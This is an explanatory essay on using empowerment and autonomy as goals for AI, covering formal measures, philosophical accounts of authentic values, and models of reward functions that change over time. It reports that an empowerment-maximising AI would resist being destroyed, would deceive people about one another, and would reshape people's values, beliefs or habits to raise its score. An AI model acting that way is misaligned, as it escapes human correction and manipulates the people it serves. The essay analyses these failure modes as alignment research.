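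The obvious remedy is to reward the assistant for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this in 110 further layouts. An assistant rewarded only for the user's empowerment had disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. With the combined reward, the bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of those 106 layouts and did not change significantly in the rest. The user reached significantly fewer goals, and the bystander reached more. The researchers weighted the two people equally but say that the right weights are an open question. The assistant also has to know what actions each bystander can take, which would be hard in a crowd.

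### Power over many possible goals

Channel capacity does not refer to goals, and it counts options that people would never manage to use. Jobst Heitzig of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research and the independent researcher Ram Potham proposed a different measure in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) to address both problems and to settle how to combine the interests of several people. A follow-up from August 2026, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derives the shape of its formulas from explicit axioms.

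The AI never tries to learn what a person wants. It considers a wide range of goals the person *might* have, where a goal is simply a set of states of the world. For each goal $g$ it estimates $C_h(g)$, the chance that person $h$ would reach the goal if they had it, with a discount for delay. The person's power, in bits, is

$$I_h = \log_2 \sum_{g} C_h(g)^{\zeta}$$

The recommended value of $\zeta$ is 2, which favours reliable options. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has $\log_2(1 + 1) = 1$ bit. Someone who can choose between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, has $\log_2(4 \times 0.5^2) = 0$ bits.

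The estimate of $C_h(g)$ relies on a model of how people behave. In the 2025 version, people sometimes act out of habit and otherwise pick better options more often than worse ones. Their choices also depend on what they expect other people to do. They expect the AI to take the worst action it has not ruled out. Heitzig and Potham chose this last assumption because it lets the AI raise people's power by making binding promises about its own behaviour, not because it is realistic.

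To combine several people, the formula gives most weight to those with the least power:

$$P = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h}$$

The 2025 paper sets $\xi = 1$ so that the AI cannot justify taking away one person's last choice between two options by giving any amount of power to another person who also has two. This protection can fail when more than one other person gains. For example, if three people have two options each, then under the formula, the AI should take away one person's choice when this gives the other two more than four options each. The 2026 paper proves that the protection holds against gains by up to $2^{\xi} - 1$ other people, so protecting the choice against gains by a thousand people would require a $\xi$ of about 10.

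The AI adds up this combined power over time, favouring steady power over fluctuating power. It chooses higher-scoring actions more often, but does not always take the highest-scoring one. This "soft" maximisation is a precaution in case the measure misses something important.

Heitzig and Potham work out how such an AI would behave in several simple situations:

- **Choosing a menu.** An AI that maximised channel capacity would offer as many options as possible. This one would stop when people began to choose badly. At one level of rationality, a person with six options picks the one they want 60% of the time, which gives about 1.1 bits. With a hundred options they would pick it only 7% of the time, and their power would fall below zero.
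- **Asking for confirmation.** If people give the wrong command 10% of the time and are fairly patient, the AI would ask them to confirm once before acting. This raises their discounted chance of getting what they wanted from 0.89 to 0.96. Asking again would lower it slightly.
- **Being switched off.** In most cases the AI would let people pause it but disable a button that destroyed it, because people would then lose its help for good. It might disable the pause button too if it thought people depended on it heavily.

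The last of these is awkward for a safety proposal, since people may want to destroy an AI precisely because its estimate of its own usefulness is wrong.

There is little evidence that the measure works in practice. In 2025 the researchers trained a simulated robot on a small grid where a locked door kept a person from a goal unknown to the robot. In all five runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. The grid contained only one person, so the test did not cover the formula for several people. The 2026 paper reports no experiments and leaves testing to a companion paper.

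### What happens when the AI can change the person

The people on these grids have fixed minds, but an assistant that talks to real people can change what they want, believe and habitually do. An empowerment measure could fail whether or not it registers such changes. If it doesn't, the AI loses nothing by causing them, and if it does, the AI may gain by causing them.

Channel capacity fails to register changes in what a person wants, because it depends only on which actions they can take and where those actions lead. If an AI talks someone with eight exits into caring about only one of them, their empowerment, measured as channel capacity, is still 3 bits. Sharma and colleagues' analysis of Claude conversations looked for people whose beliefs and values had gone wrong while their options stayed the same, and channel capacity would not detect any of those cases.

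At any single moment, no causal path leads from a person's desires to their channel capacity, so the AI has no control incentive on those desires. A path appears when the AI counts empowerment over time, because what people want affects where they end up. Someone who spends their savings on a long holiday has fewer options afterwards than someone who keeps the money. The AI could therefore raise its score by making the person thriftier, through the path action → desires → later choices → later options → score.

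Effective empowerment creates a more direct incentive to influence the person, because its formula includes their habits. Someone who walks home the same way every evening, through a junction with four roads, adds nothing to the score there. If the AI got them to pick a road at random, the score would rise by 2 bits, even though they would have no more roads to choose from and might get home late.

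The two training methods described above avoid this incentive, but only as a side effect of making the calculation manageable. Ellis and colleagues' assistant learned from finished programs written by another language model, so it had no person to influence during training. Yang and colleagues' program estimates empowerment as if people moved at random, so their real habits do not affect the estimate. An assistant trained on live interactions, with effective empowerment calculated as defined, would have neither protection.

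Heitzig and Potham's measure is vulnerable in both ways. It averages over everything a person might want, so an AI would lose nothing by talking someone out of a lifelong ambition. The averaging does remove one version of the savings problem. The AI predicts people's behaviour as if they might have any goal, so it would not expect to gain by giving them thriftier goals. But the AI's model includes people's habits, rationality and beliefs about others, and it can gain by shaping each of these.

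Heitzig and Potham say that the AI will have an incentive to seek states in which people are more rational. Much of what it would do to get there would be welcome, such as giving people clearer information or encouraging a night's sleep before a big decision. But love, grief and loyalty also make people less reliable at pursuing an arbitrary goal, so the measure would favour a world with less of them.

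The incentive to influence beliefs is worse. Both papers warn that the AI might give people false beliefs about one another when accurate beliefs would leave everyone with less power. For example, two fishing crews might share a lake, each willing to limit its catch only if it thinks the other is doing the same. Neither is doing so, but an AI could tell each crew that the other is. Both would then cut their catch, the fish would recover, and both crews would have more options, but the AI would have deceived them. Heitzig and Potham suggest a penalty for any gap between what people believe about others' behaviour and what the AI predicts. They are not sure the deception would be undesirable, however, since it happens only when it increases people's power by Heitzig and Potham's measure.

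The penalty would help in the fishing case, but it would cover only false beliefs about other people's behaviour, not those about the AI or anything else. It also requires the AI to estimate what people believe, which adds another possible source of error. Heitzig and Potham raise the related worry that training might make the AI's whole model of human behaviour convenient but inaccurate. The AI's score would then rise because it overestimated how well people could use their options, without anyone becoming freer.

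There may also be a limit to how much empowerment anyone should want. David Abel has proposed a counterpart to empowerment called *plasticity*, which measures how much an agent's observations can influence what it does. Sensorimotor AI's *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2026) reports that Abel proved no agent can have the maximum of both. An AI that maximised a person's empowerment would therefore leave their actions less open to influence from what they observe than they could have been, and being able to learn from experience is part of what most people mean by autonomy.

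### Cannell's defence and Byrnes's objection

In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022), Jacob Cannell argues for empowerment as a goal for advanced AI. Health, knowledge, wealth and influence help people get whatever they want in the long run, so an AI that plans far enough ahead for someone would do much the same things regardless of their values. Cannell concludes that safe AI does not need a detailed model of human values and can simply empower people.

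Cannell accepts that such an AI would try to change us. It might use "clever words" to steer people towards greater future empowerment, and eventually alter their minds once those minds became the main limit on what they could do. Cannell expects these changes to be in our long-term interest, for the same reason that empowerment is. In Cannell's view, the values that conflict with empowerment are mostly tied to sex and reproduction, and are the most likely to fade anyway as people move beyond biology.

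A commenter on the essay tested this with two versions of the same week. In the first, the AI gathers resources on Monday and gives them to a person on Tuesday. In the second, it spends Monday brainwashing the person to want more power, and from Tuesday on the person gathers more resources themselves. The commenter asked how the formula could allow the first and rule out the second. Cannell answered that an AI more capable than people would do better to generate the wealth itself than to turn a person into someone who could.

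That may well be true, but it is a claim about efficiency, and the AI could do both. An AI that had made someone a fortune would still score higher if they lost interest in everything the fortune could buy, because they would then keep the money. Cannell agrees that a long-term view favours saving over spending, and proposes to fix this by using learned human values for the short term and keeping empowerment for the long term, which is why the title includes "almost".

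Another commenter cited an experiment in which an AI copilot helped people land a simulated spacecraft. When the designers put too much weight on the pilot's empowerment, the copilot overrode the pilot and hovered, because a craft close to the ground has fewer places to go. Cannell replied that the game was too short, and that a pilot with limited fuel and years of life ahead would keep more options by landing safely. The commenter answered that somebody still has to choose how far ahead the AI looks. An AI that looks only a little way ahead hovers, and one that looks too far ahead never lets people spend anything. People also sometimes want to give up options, as protesters do when they chain themselves to a tree.

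In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Steven Byrnes raises the deeper objection that people's goals are not settled in advance and that others can manipulate those goals, so "helping people get what they want" is not a definite aim. Byrnes thinks Cannell dismissed this problem by saying, in a short passage, that powerful AI systems will have to solve such difficulties for themselves anyway. That is not quite fair to Cannell, since the passage is about how an AI should represent its own influence on the world, and Cannell's essay discusses changes to human values elsewhere.

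But Byrnes also explains why an AI that understands its own empowerment might not understand ours. An AI whose goal is to make paperclips has reason to protect that goal, because changing it would lead to fewer paperclips. People, however, do not fully know what they want from the distant future and are still finding out. When they object to manipulation, they are expressing a preference about how that process should go, and an AI with a fixed goal has no such process of its own to learn from.

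Cannell's argument is strongest when a person's aims are stable and the AI only helps achieve them, as with the locked door. It is weaker when the AI can affect those aims, because greater wealth and influence would serve almost any values, including ones the AI has just instilled. The AI could therefore empower people while replacing what they cared about, and no empowerment formula determines which values are a person's own.

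Heitzig and Potham describe a middle course, in which the AI gradually learns what people want and gives those goals more weight than other goals. This would make its help more relevant, and it could no longer talk someone out of an ambition without penalty. But its score would then depend on what people want, so the AI could raise it by getting them to want things easier to reach.

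## Autonomy produced by someone else

An AI that helps people get what they want can also change what they want. It is unclear whether people still act autonomously when the AI has partly shaped the values they act on. Philosophers debated this problem, mostly through stories about brainwashing, long before anyone proposed autonomy as a goal for AI.

### Ann and Beth

Alfred Mele told the best-known of these stories in *Autonomous Agents* (1995). Ann and Beth are equally gifted philosophers in the same department. Ann works twelve hours every day and loves it. Beth values many other things above philosophy and has thought carefully for years about why. Their dean wants Beth to be as productive as Ann but can't persuade her. So the dean hires psychologists to find out which values motivate Ann, and brainwashers to secretly give Beth the same values and remove any that compete with them.

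Beth now works as hard as Ann and enjoys it as much. If she asks herself whether this is a good way to live, she decides that it is, for the reasons Ann would give. Mele calls the two women psychological twins. Their present values are the same, yet most people feel that Ann's values are her own and Beth's are not.

Suppose the dean is an AI rewarded for Beth's autonomy. The measure is a long interview about whether she acts on her values, feels torn between them, and stands by them when she thinks them over. The old Beth had many commitments and sometimes had to neglect one for another, whereas the new Beth has one ruling passion and a job that lets her pursue it, so her score goes up.

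### The paradox as an argument

1. An AI rewarded for a person's autonomy will select that person's motives when doing so raises its score.
2. A person is autonomous only if their motives are their own.
3. Motives that someone else selected for a person are not that person's own.
4. So the AI can succeed by its measure while making the person less autonomous.

Premise 1 follows from how the reward works. A person's motives affect how autonomous they appear, so the AI can affect its score by influencing those motives. To make the premise false, designers would have to build an AI that gains nothing by changing people's motives, which would mean giving up at least part of the original goal.

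Premise 2 is close to a standard definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* describes being autonomous as acting on motives, reasons or values that are one's own. Governing yourself in this sense is different from having options, so someone who thinks autonomy is just a matter of having options, as an empowerment measure assumes, would deny the premise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) points out that governing yourself doesn't guarantee more options in future. Beth's case shows that keeping your options doesn't guarantee self-government either, since she can still do everything she could do before.

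*Human autonomy in the age of artificial intelligence* (Prunkl, 2022) distinguishes *agency* from *authenticity*. Agency is the ability to act on your values, with meaningful options to choose from. Authenticity means that those values are not the product of manipulation or other distorting influences. The dean left Beth's agency intact but, in most people's view, destroyed her authenticity.

Most of the philosophical dispute is about premise 3.

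### Desires that fit together

Harry Frankfurt would reject premise 3, because he thought the origin of a motive doesn't matter to whether a person acts freely on it. People have desires about the world, such as the desire for a drug, and also desires about their own desires. An unwilling addict craves the drug but wishes that the craving did not move them, while a willing addict is glad that it does. Frankfurt thought that people act freely when they act on a desire they want to be moved by. His account is *structural* because it considers only how a person's desires relate to one another now.

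Beth wants to work and wants that desire to move her, so she passes. Weimer (2009), in *Beyond History*, reads Frankfurt as accepting this result, though Frankfurt was writing about free action and responsibility rather than autonomy specifically. The position has some merit because Ann's values have outside causes too. She did not choose her temperament, her parents or the teacher who first gave her a philosophy book. Anyone who argues that outside causes make Beth's values foreign to her has to explain why they don't do the same to Ann's.

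If the structural account is an AI's target, though, the AI could easily satisfy it in the wrong way, by producing the fit between a person's desires directly. Suppose someone smokes and wishes they didn't want to. An AI could help them lose the craving or persuade them to be happy about it. Either would bring their desires into line, and the second might well be easier.

David Shoemaker proposes that a brainwashed person must lack the ability to reflect critically on the implanted values and alter them. Weimer answers that a brainwasher can leave this ability intact and simply place the new values at the centre of the victim's identity. When she examines her life, she will mostly use those values to judge everything else and will seldom question them. An AI scored on people's capacity for reflection would have a reason to do the same. It could preserve or even strengthen that capacity while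 choosing the values people reflect with.

### How the values arose

*Historical* accounts are about how someone came to have a value. On Mele's account, people do not hold a value authentically if they acquired it in a way that bypassed their capacities for control over their own mental life, such as the capacities to assess and revise their values, and if the bypassing left them practically unable to shed it. Mele adds further conditions, for example that they didn't arrange the bypassing themselves. The brainwashers bypassed Beth's capacities, so her new values are not authentic. Mele therefore accepts a narrower version of premise 3, in which the problem is the method of selection.

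A desire can also have a good history and still not be autonomous. In Mele's example, an addiction specialist decides after careful thought to become addicted to heroin so that she can study addiction from the inside. Later she concludes that the experiment is too dangerous and wants to stop, but she can't get rid of the desire. She no longer has it autonomously, even though she developed it that way. To handle such cases, Mele once proposed that a person must either be able to shed a desire or not rationally judge it best to do so. Weimer argues that full autonomy in some part of life requires control when people form their values, while they keep them, and when they decide whether to act on them. The actions don't have to succeed, which is another difference from empowerment.

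John Christman's account gives the person more say. In an early version, a value was autonomous if the person approved, or would have approved, of how it developed, and the approval did not come from irrationality or a lack of self-awareness. In the later version, a value is the person's own only if they would not feel alienated from it if they reflected on it at length, with an adequate description of how they came to have it. Prunkl argues from this that watching what users do cannot show whether an AI system manipulates them, so researchers should also ask whether users endorse their decisions after a chance to reflect critically.

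That would catch a careless manipulator. If someone told Beth what the dean had done, she might be horrified, which would count against her new values. But a more careful dean would also have made her grateful. Even after learning the whole story and thinking about it clearly, she would conclude that the brainwashers had done her a favour. Weimer has a similar worry about Christman's later account, because a person's present mind determines how they would respond, so psychological twins are likely to respond alike.

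Christman could answer that the test requires undistorted reflection, and that the implanted gratitude distorts Beth's. But anyone applying the test would then have to decide which influences distort reflection and which inform it, and that is very close to the question the test was supposed to settle.

Mele's account is harder to satisfy through manipulation, because no later change in Beth's attitude can alter what happened to her. But an AI could choose a method that meets the account's conditions from the start. It could spend a year sending Beth excellent books, introducing her to happy and hard-working philosophers, and raising fair objections to the way she spends her weekends. She would consider each of these with all her faculties, so nothing would bypass them. If the AI could predict her responses well enough, it would still decide which values she ended up with, just as the dean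 did.

Mele's condition for keeping a desire wouldn't help much here, because it is satisfied as long as Beth never judges it best to give the desire up, and the AI could ensure that too. It is much less obvious in this case than in the original one whether her new values are her own. Some people would say the AI had simply persuaded her.

### Preferences that shrink to fit

Wants can also change in a suspicious way without anyone implanting them. Jon Elster's example is the fox in the fable, which can't reach some grapes and decides it doesn't want them. Elster called this *adaptive preference formation*, in which preferences come to match the available options, and thought that preferences formed this way were not autonomous. Later writers, including Amartya Sen and Natalie Stoljar, have discussed people who come to embrace the oppressive conditions they live under.

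On a structural account, there is nothing wrong with the fox, because it no longer wants the grapes and is content not to want them. A historical account at least depends on the right question, which is whether the fox would stand by its new taste if it understood that it stopped wanting the grapes because the branch was too high to reach.

If an AI's score depends on how much of what people want they can get, the AI can raise it either by helping them get more of what they want or by making them stop wanting what they can't get. It might do the latter without arguing, by controlling what people see. Prunkl reports early evidence that recommendation systems can have this effect when they pre-select content, and suggests that people's tendency to trust a computer's suggestions may strengthen the effect.

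Some adapted preferences are healthy. A runner who ruins a knee and comes to love swimming has adapted to fewer options, but it would be odd to call that love inauthentic. Elster distinguished the fox's change in preference, which happens without its awareness, from a person's deliberate attempt to reshape their own desires. That distinction is useful for people acting alone, but an AI can deliberately change a person's preferences without the person's awareness.

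### Influence that creates autonomy

Education is the best reason to think that premise 3, as stated, is false. Parents and teachers select some of the motives children end up with, such as caring about evidence or keeping promises. Children would be less autonomous if nobody taught them to think about their impulses. It is unclear what Mele's account implies about very young children, who have few capacities to bypass. Those capacities develop partly through other people's efforts.

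According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, early feminist writers had a related complaint: they suspected that the ideal of autonomy assumed a self-sufficient person untouched by social relationships. If having motives of one's own required being such a person, nobody would be autonomous, and the paradox would arise even without AI.

One way to distinguish a good school from the dean comes from a commenter on Steven Byrnes's *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, who proposes that counsel helps someone reason more clearly about what is good, while manipulation leads them away from it. By this definition, parents who try to convince a child to choose school over drugs are not manipulating the child, even if they are working against what the child currently wants. This fits ordinary judgements well, but it requires the influencer to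 know what is good, and the dean was presumably confident of knowing that too.

Another possible difference is that good schools produce people who can reject what the school taught them. This is more promising because it doesn't require agreement about which values are correct, but it is still hard to turn into a reward. An AI scored on how often its pupils disagreed with it could teach them to disagree about things that don't matter.

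### Legitimate and illegitimate value change

Nora Ammann, who works on AI alignment, asks from the designer's perspective which ways of changing someone's values are *legitimate*. The term comes from political philosophy, where an election can be legitimate whoever wins. It describes the process rather than the result, because changing someone's values also changes the standards by which they would judge the result.

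Ammann's examples are three people who come to love jazz. Daniel is bored by it but suspects he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening closely and going to concerts until he hears what a friend hears in it. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and coercive psychological techniques to make its members love it. Finley becomes obsessed after an algorithm recommends one jazz video after another. Most people would call Daniel's change legitimate and Elsa's illegitimate, even though both end up with the same harmless taste.

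Ammann proposes judging a change by self-determination, meaning how far the person directed it and whether they could have slowed, stopped or redirected it along the way. Daniel could have given up at any point, while the cult worked to prevent Elsa from doing so. Finley's case is in between. Nobody forced Finley to watch, but Finley never set out to explore jazz, and the platform chose the videos to serve its own revenue. On this view, premise 3 holds to the extent that the person did not steer the change.

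According to Ammann, an AI can fail people by causing illegitimate change, as a recommender does if it shapes people's tastes to match its predictions, or by blocking legitimate change. On the second failure, Ammann builds on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's idea of *value collapse*, in which people replace a rich value with an explicit measure and stop noticing what the measure leaves out. Students who focus on their grades, for example, may lose sight of curiosity. A human recruiter may come across an unusual candidate and realise that the firm has been looking for the wrong thing. An AI that screens applications against fixed criteria would reject that candidate, and the firm would never discover its mistake.

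This second risk makes caution harder. An assistant that protected its owner's present values from every influence would stop the owner from becoming Daniel. An autonomy score is also an explicit measure, so if an AI coached people towards a high score, they might come to care about whatever the score counted.

Readers of Ammann's work raised several objections to the criterion:

- **Some good changes do not pass through a person's reasoning.** Antidepressants can change what someone values by acting on the brain, and few people would call that illegitimate. Consent seems to explain the difference, but someone might consent to a drug that cures most patients and happens to make them psychotic.
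- **A series of free choices can end somewhere terrible.** Imagine a pill that pays a million dollars and makes you 1% more like a mass murderer. Each pill makes you more willing to take the next. You choose every step, and your former self would be appalled by the result.
- **Some changes are worth making even though you can't stop halfway.** The objector compares them to crossing a hanging bridge on which it is dangerous to stop.
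- **Our most basic values should not change at all.** On this view, what looks like value change is a change in our ideas about how to serve those values. The objector admits that real people are not coherent enough to have such a fixed core.

Ammann acknowledges the appeal of the bridge example, but accepts that the criterion would normally forbid pressing a button that made everyone in the world peaceful, because Ammann thinks giving up on legitimacy would risk much worse. The pills example is a stronger objection to the criterion because it suggests that self-determination is not enough to make a change acceptable. Ammann says the criterion is only a starting point and plans to test it on parenting and education, where the person cannot yet direct much of the change.

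### Byrnes's argument from free will

Byrnes suspects that these definitions keep running into problems because what they try to define does not exist. In a post written between 2025 and May 2026, Byrnes traces our idea of manipulation to a mistaken picture of free will.

When we can't predict what an animal or a person will do next, we tend to treat the unpredictability as part of their nature rather than a gap in our knowledge. If their behaviour still reliably leads to the same result, we say they want that result. For example, you can't predict every movement of someone's hand as they reach for their coffee, but you can predict they will drink it.

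Byrnes argues that we apply the same picture to ourselves, and so imagine a self that is the ultimate source of its own wants. Explanations that trace those wants to earlier causes then feel like a threat. For example, people who learn that a hormone from their empty stomach is making them want food may feel slightly like puppets.

Suppose Bob manipulates Ahmed into pressing a button by lying about what it does. We trace the action back past Ahmed to Bob's free will and conclude that Bob used Ahmed as an instrument. But everyone's wants have causes, including Bob's, so the tracing has no natural place to stop. Byrnes adds that whether people call an influence counsel or manipulation depends partly on whether they approve of it.

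If Byrnes is right, premises 2 and 3 both fail, because there is no definite fact about which motives are a person's own. Designers would still want an AI that did not do to people what the dean did to Beth, but they would have no exact way to specify this. Byrnes expects that a very capable AI would see people much as a programmer sees software, as systems that respond predictably to what is done to them. The better it could predict someone, the less use it would have for the idea of leaving them free to decide. A rule against manipulation might then not constrain it much. People who are good at influencing others already tend to describe what they do as inspiration or leadership.

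Byrnes currently guesses that manipulation, empowerment and several related concepts have no "True Name", or at least none that would be useful for alignment. A True Name is a precise definition that would remain accurate even when a powerful AI optimised for it.

### Replies from compatibilists

Philosophers have long debated a similar argument. *Compatibilists* believe that people can act freely and be responsible even if earlier causes determine everything they do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Compatibilism* sets out a common objection. An agent manipulated into an action by someone else is not free, even if they meet all the compatibilist's conditions for acting freely. An agent whose action has ordinary determining causes is no different in any relevant respect, so that agent is not free either.

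Derk Pereboom's version, from 2001, uses four cases in which a man called Plum commits the same murder for the same selfish reasons. In the first, neuroscientists control Plum's reasoning from moment to moment. In the second, they programmed him at the start of life. In the third, a strict upbringing made him selfish, and in the fourth, the causes are the ordinary ones that everybody has. Pereboom thinks no difference between one case and the next is enough to make an unfree act free. The series is uncomfortable for education because it places upbringing between programming and ordinary causes.

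Some compatibilists reply that a manipulated agent can be free, which is Frankfurt's answer about Beth. Others look for a relevant difference in the agent's history, such as whether the influence worked through their capacities or bypassed them. This second reply also answers much of Byrnes's argument, because it doesn't require an uncaused self. On this view, Ann's values and Beth's both had causes, but only the causes of Beth's values bypassed her capacities.

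A commenter made a similar point to Byrnes without the philosophy. In the commenter's example, one agent tells another falsehoods, and the second acts on the resulting false beliefs in a way that serves the first agent's preferences at the expense of the second's. This describes deception without mentioning free will. Byrnes replied that single examples may avoid the idea of free will even though it affects how people think about manipulation in general. Byrnes also said that he discussed free will mainly to get readers to take seriously the possibility that no precise definition exists.

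That is a more modest claim than the post's title suggests. Byrnes accepts that a confused intuition can have a well-defined concept close to it, so the case against a definition has to show that particular candidates fail. Deception is fairly easy to define, but it doesn't cover the AI that sent Beth excellent books, which never lied to her. Another commenter suggested looking at who benefits, so that persuading you of something is counsel if it's for your own good and manipulation if it's bad for you and good for me. Under that test, an AI whose only goal was your autonomy could call everything it did counsel.

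A third candidate comes from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's *reflection principle*, the idea that, roughly, you should trust the opinions you expect to hold later, with exceptions such as when you expect to be drunk. The commenter who proposed it calls a way of changing your mind legitimate if you would trust the opinions it would give you. Many people refuse heroin although they expect they would enjoy it and want more, because they don't trust that change. The commenter expects a full account of what makes a process trustworthy to be as complicated as human values. Byrnes found the word helpful but did not think it gave manipulation a True Name.

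There was also an argument that a precise concept must exist even if nobody has found it. A general-purpose mind probably solves problems by splitting them into smaller ones. The part working on one small problem could often do better by taking over the parts working on others. A mind whose parts did this constantly would get nothing done, so any mind that works must have some way of stopping its parts from manipulating one another. Byrnes answered that human brains do not have such separate parts, and that people keep the larger goal in the background while they work on a detail. Even if the argument succeeds, it may not resolve the dispute about Beth, because that dispute is over which goals are hers, while the parts of a mind already serve a shared goal that determines what counts as interference.

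### Leaving the judgement to people

A precise definition may not be necessary, since many useful concepts have borderline cases and Beth's is not one of them. One commenter said that consent turns some kinds of influence into therapy or coaching. Another replied that consent is a prediction that you will be glad of the changes, and that people who agree to therapy sometimes decide later that the therapist manipulated them.

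Another commenter agreed with Byrnes that there is no exact line between help and manipulation, but thought that people could draw one well enough for practical purposes. The commenter would tell an AI not to influence them in any way they would consider manipulation, and to report borderline cases so that they could decide. This would work best with an AI that mainly wanted to follow instructions. An AI that also wanted something else would at least have to admit it. The commenter imagined an AI that likes pink ponies and confesses that it has been describing futures in ways that make ponies sound wonderful, which the user could then allow or forbid.

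The objection was that the AI would still search for whatever produced the most ponies, among all the influences that the user would not call manipulation. It might steer the user away from asking the awkward question, or arrange for someone else to ask it. The user in the story would see nothing wrong, but the same person reading the story beforehand can see that something has gone badly wrong and would switch the AI off. The first commenter was less troubled, and thought that a person whom an honest AI could talk into a future full of ponies probably liked ponies. They disagree about whether to trust the user's judgment before or after talking to the AI.

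## Choosing which version of a changing person should judge

People can disagree with their own earlier judgement even when nobody has lied to them. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) give the example of Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and help her order fast food. The assistant then has to choose between her earlier instruction and her current one.

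In a second version of the story, the designers trained the assistant to maximise Alice's future satisfaction. During training, it learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than constantly encouraging her to eat well. So it soothes her and supports her unhealthy eating. She ends up truly satisfied, though her earlier self might have been horrified.

In two experiments in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people who had shared their emotions with an AI in a short conversation became more likely to choose an AI over a human for sharing emotions in future. They made that choice immediately after the conversation, so the effect may not have lasted. The researchers then ran a month-long study with OpenAI to find out. A developer who scored such a chatbot by whether people wanted to come back would be relying on preferences the chatbot had already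 changed.

### A model in which the evaluation can change

The usual mathematical model of an AI's decisions is the Markov decision process. It consists of the possible states of the world, the AI's possible actions, a rule for how actions change the world, and one fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues replace the fixed function with a whole family of them. They call the result a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, or *dynamic-reward model* for short:

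$$M = \langle S, \Theta, A, T, R_\theta \rangle$$

$S$ is the set of states of the world and $A$ the set of actions. $\Theta$ is the set of cognitive states the person could be in. A cognitive state $\theta$ includes anything about the person that affects how they evaluate the AI's behaviour, such as their preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function $R_\theta$. The rule $T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$ gives the probability of the next state of the world and the next cognitive state, so an action can change both what happens to a person and what they think of it.

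Each reward function also evaluates moments when the person is in a different cognitive state. For example, someone sober can have firm views about what their friends should let them do when drunk. This is why Carroll and colleagues use a separate reward function for each cognitive state, rather than a single one that includes the person's mood and preferences among the facts about the world. On its most natural reading, a single function would record how Alice rates fast food when she wants it, but not what she thought earlier about being given it later.

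The AI plans over a fixed number of steps, $H$, called the *horizon*. A policy is optimal under a cognitive state $\theta$ if no other policy has a higher expected total reward over those steps when $R_\theta$ is used to evaluate every step. A situation is *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is optimal under every cognitive state the person could come to have. If such a policy exists, the AI can follow it. Otherwise, the designers have to decide which cognitive states' evaluations count, and their decision also determines which changes to the person the AI has an incentive to cause.

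### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the paper's main example, an AI chooses at each step whether to show Bob conspiracy theories. If it does, he becomes a conspiracy theorist or remains one. If it does nothing, he stays in his natural state or returns to it. His ratings of each step depend on which state he is in:

| | Natural Bob | Converted Bob |
|---|---|---|
| AI does nothing | 10 | −100 |
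| AI shows conspiracy theories | −100 | 100 |

Natural Bob wants never to see this material, even if he becomes a conspiracy theorist, while Converted Bob wants always to see it, even if he stops being one. No policy is best according to both sets of preferences, so the situation is normatively ambiguous.

Suppose the designers add up how Bob rates each step at the time, $\sum_t R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$, so that each moment is judged by the Bob who lives through it. The first conspiracy theory scores $-100$, but by the next step Bob has changed, and each further one scores 100. Over $H$ steps, converting him scores $-100 + 100(H-1)$ and leaving him alone scores $10H$. With two steps the AI leaves him alone, which scores 20 rather than 0. With three it converts him, which scores 100 rather than 30, and the gap widens with each further step. Carroll and colleagues think that recommender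 systems trained by reinforcement learning to maximise engagement have an objective of this kind, since every click comes from the user as they are at that moment.

The choice of judge makes a large difference over ten steps:

| Whose ratings count | AI never shows them | AI always shows them |
|---|---|---|
| Bob at each moment | 100 | 800 |
| Natural Bob throughout | 100 | −1,000 |
| Converted Bob throughout | −1,000 | 1,000 |
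| Bob as he is at the end | 100 | 1,000 |

Carroll and colleagues argue that, even if the ratings are right, the first row shows that converting Bob is best for him only under two contested assumptions: that a person's welfare is the sum of its moments, and that 100 points from one Bob are worth the same as 100 from the other. A defender of the first row could also say that natural Bob should have objected more strongly if he faced ten steps of this instead of three, since a rating below −800 for the first step would have stopped the AI. But converted Bob could then rate each of his steps at 200 instead of 100, and natural Bob would have to object more strongly still. The ratings would grow without limit, and they would measure how much each Bob wanted to win rather than how good or bad anything was for him.

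### Judging by the final evaluation

People often understand their choices better in hindsight, which is a reason to let them judge at the end. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) studies people whose moral choices about allocating kidneys to patients changed over time. An AI should follow someone's later choices if they reflect preferences that have become well formed, but if the preferences are still forming, developers should wait and keep presenting new cases. The paper adds that an AI should perhaps ignore some changes, so developers need to know why someone changed their mind before deciding which answers to use.

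Hindsight is a much weaker standard when the AI can influence it. If only a person's final ratings count, any influence is permissible as long as the person is pleased afterward. In Bob's case, natural Bob's objection drops out of the sum because converted Bob rates the first step too, and he approves of it. Under this rule, converting Bob gives a higher total even if there is only one step, since he ends that step as a conspiracy theorist and rates it 100, whereas he would have rated it 10 if left alone.

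Carroll and colleagues compare this rule to ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback, because annotators judge a reply only after reading it. The comparison requires treating a slight shift in an annotator's opinion as a change of cognitive state, which they admit is a stretch. The comparison fits better when a user gives a thumbs-up to a whole conversation that has just ended.

### Judging by the initial evaluation

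Designers could instead find out at the start what someone wants and have the AI keep pursuing that. A common way of training AI comes close to this by first learning a reward function from people and then optimising it. If later changes of mind can't affect the score, the AI seems to have no reason to cause them.

This protects natural Bob. But if the designers first ask Bob when he is already a conspiracy theorist, the AI will show him conspiracy theories forever. If he somehow returns to his natural state and no longer wants to see them, the AI will convert him again, because his present view doesn't count. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. Asking him again every year might not end the lock-in, because the AI will have kept him a conspiracy theorist who gives the same answer.

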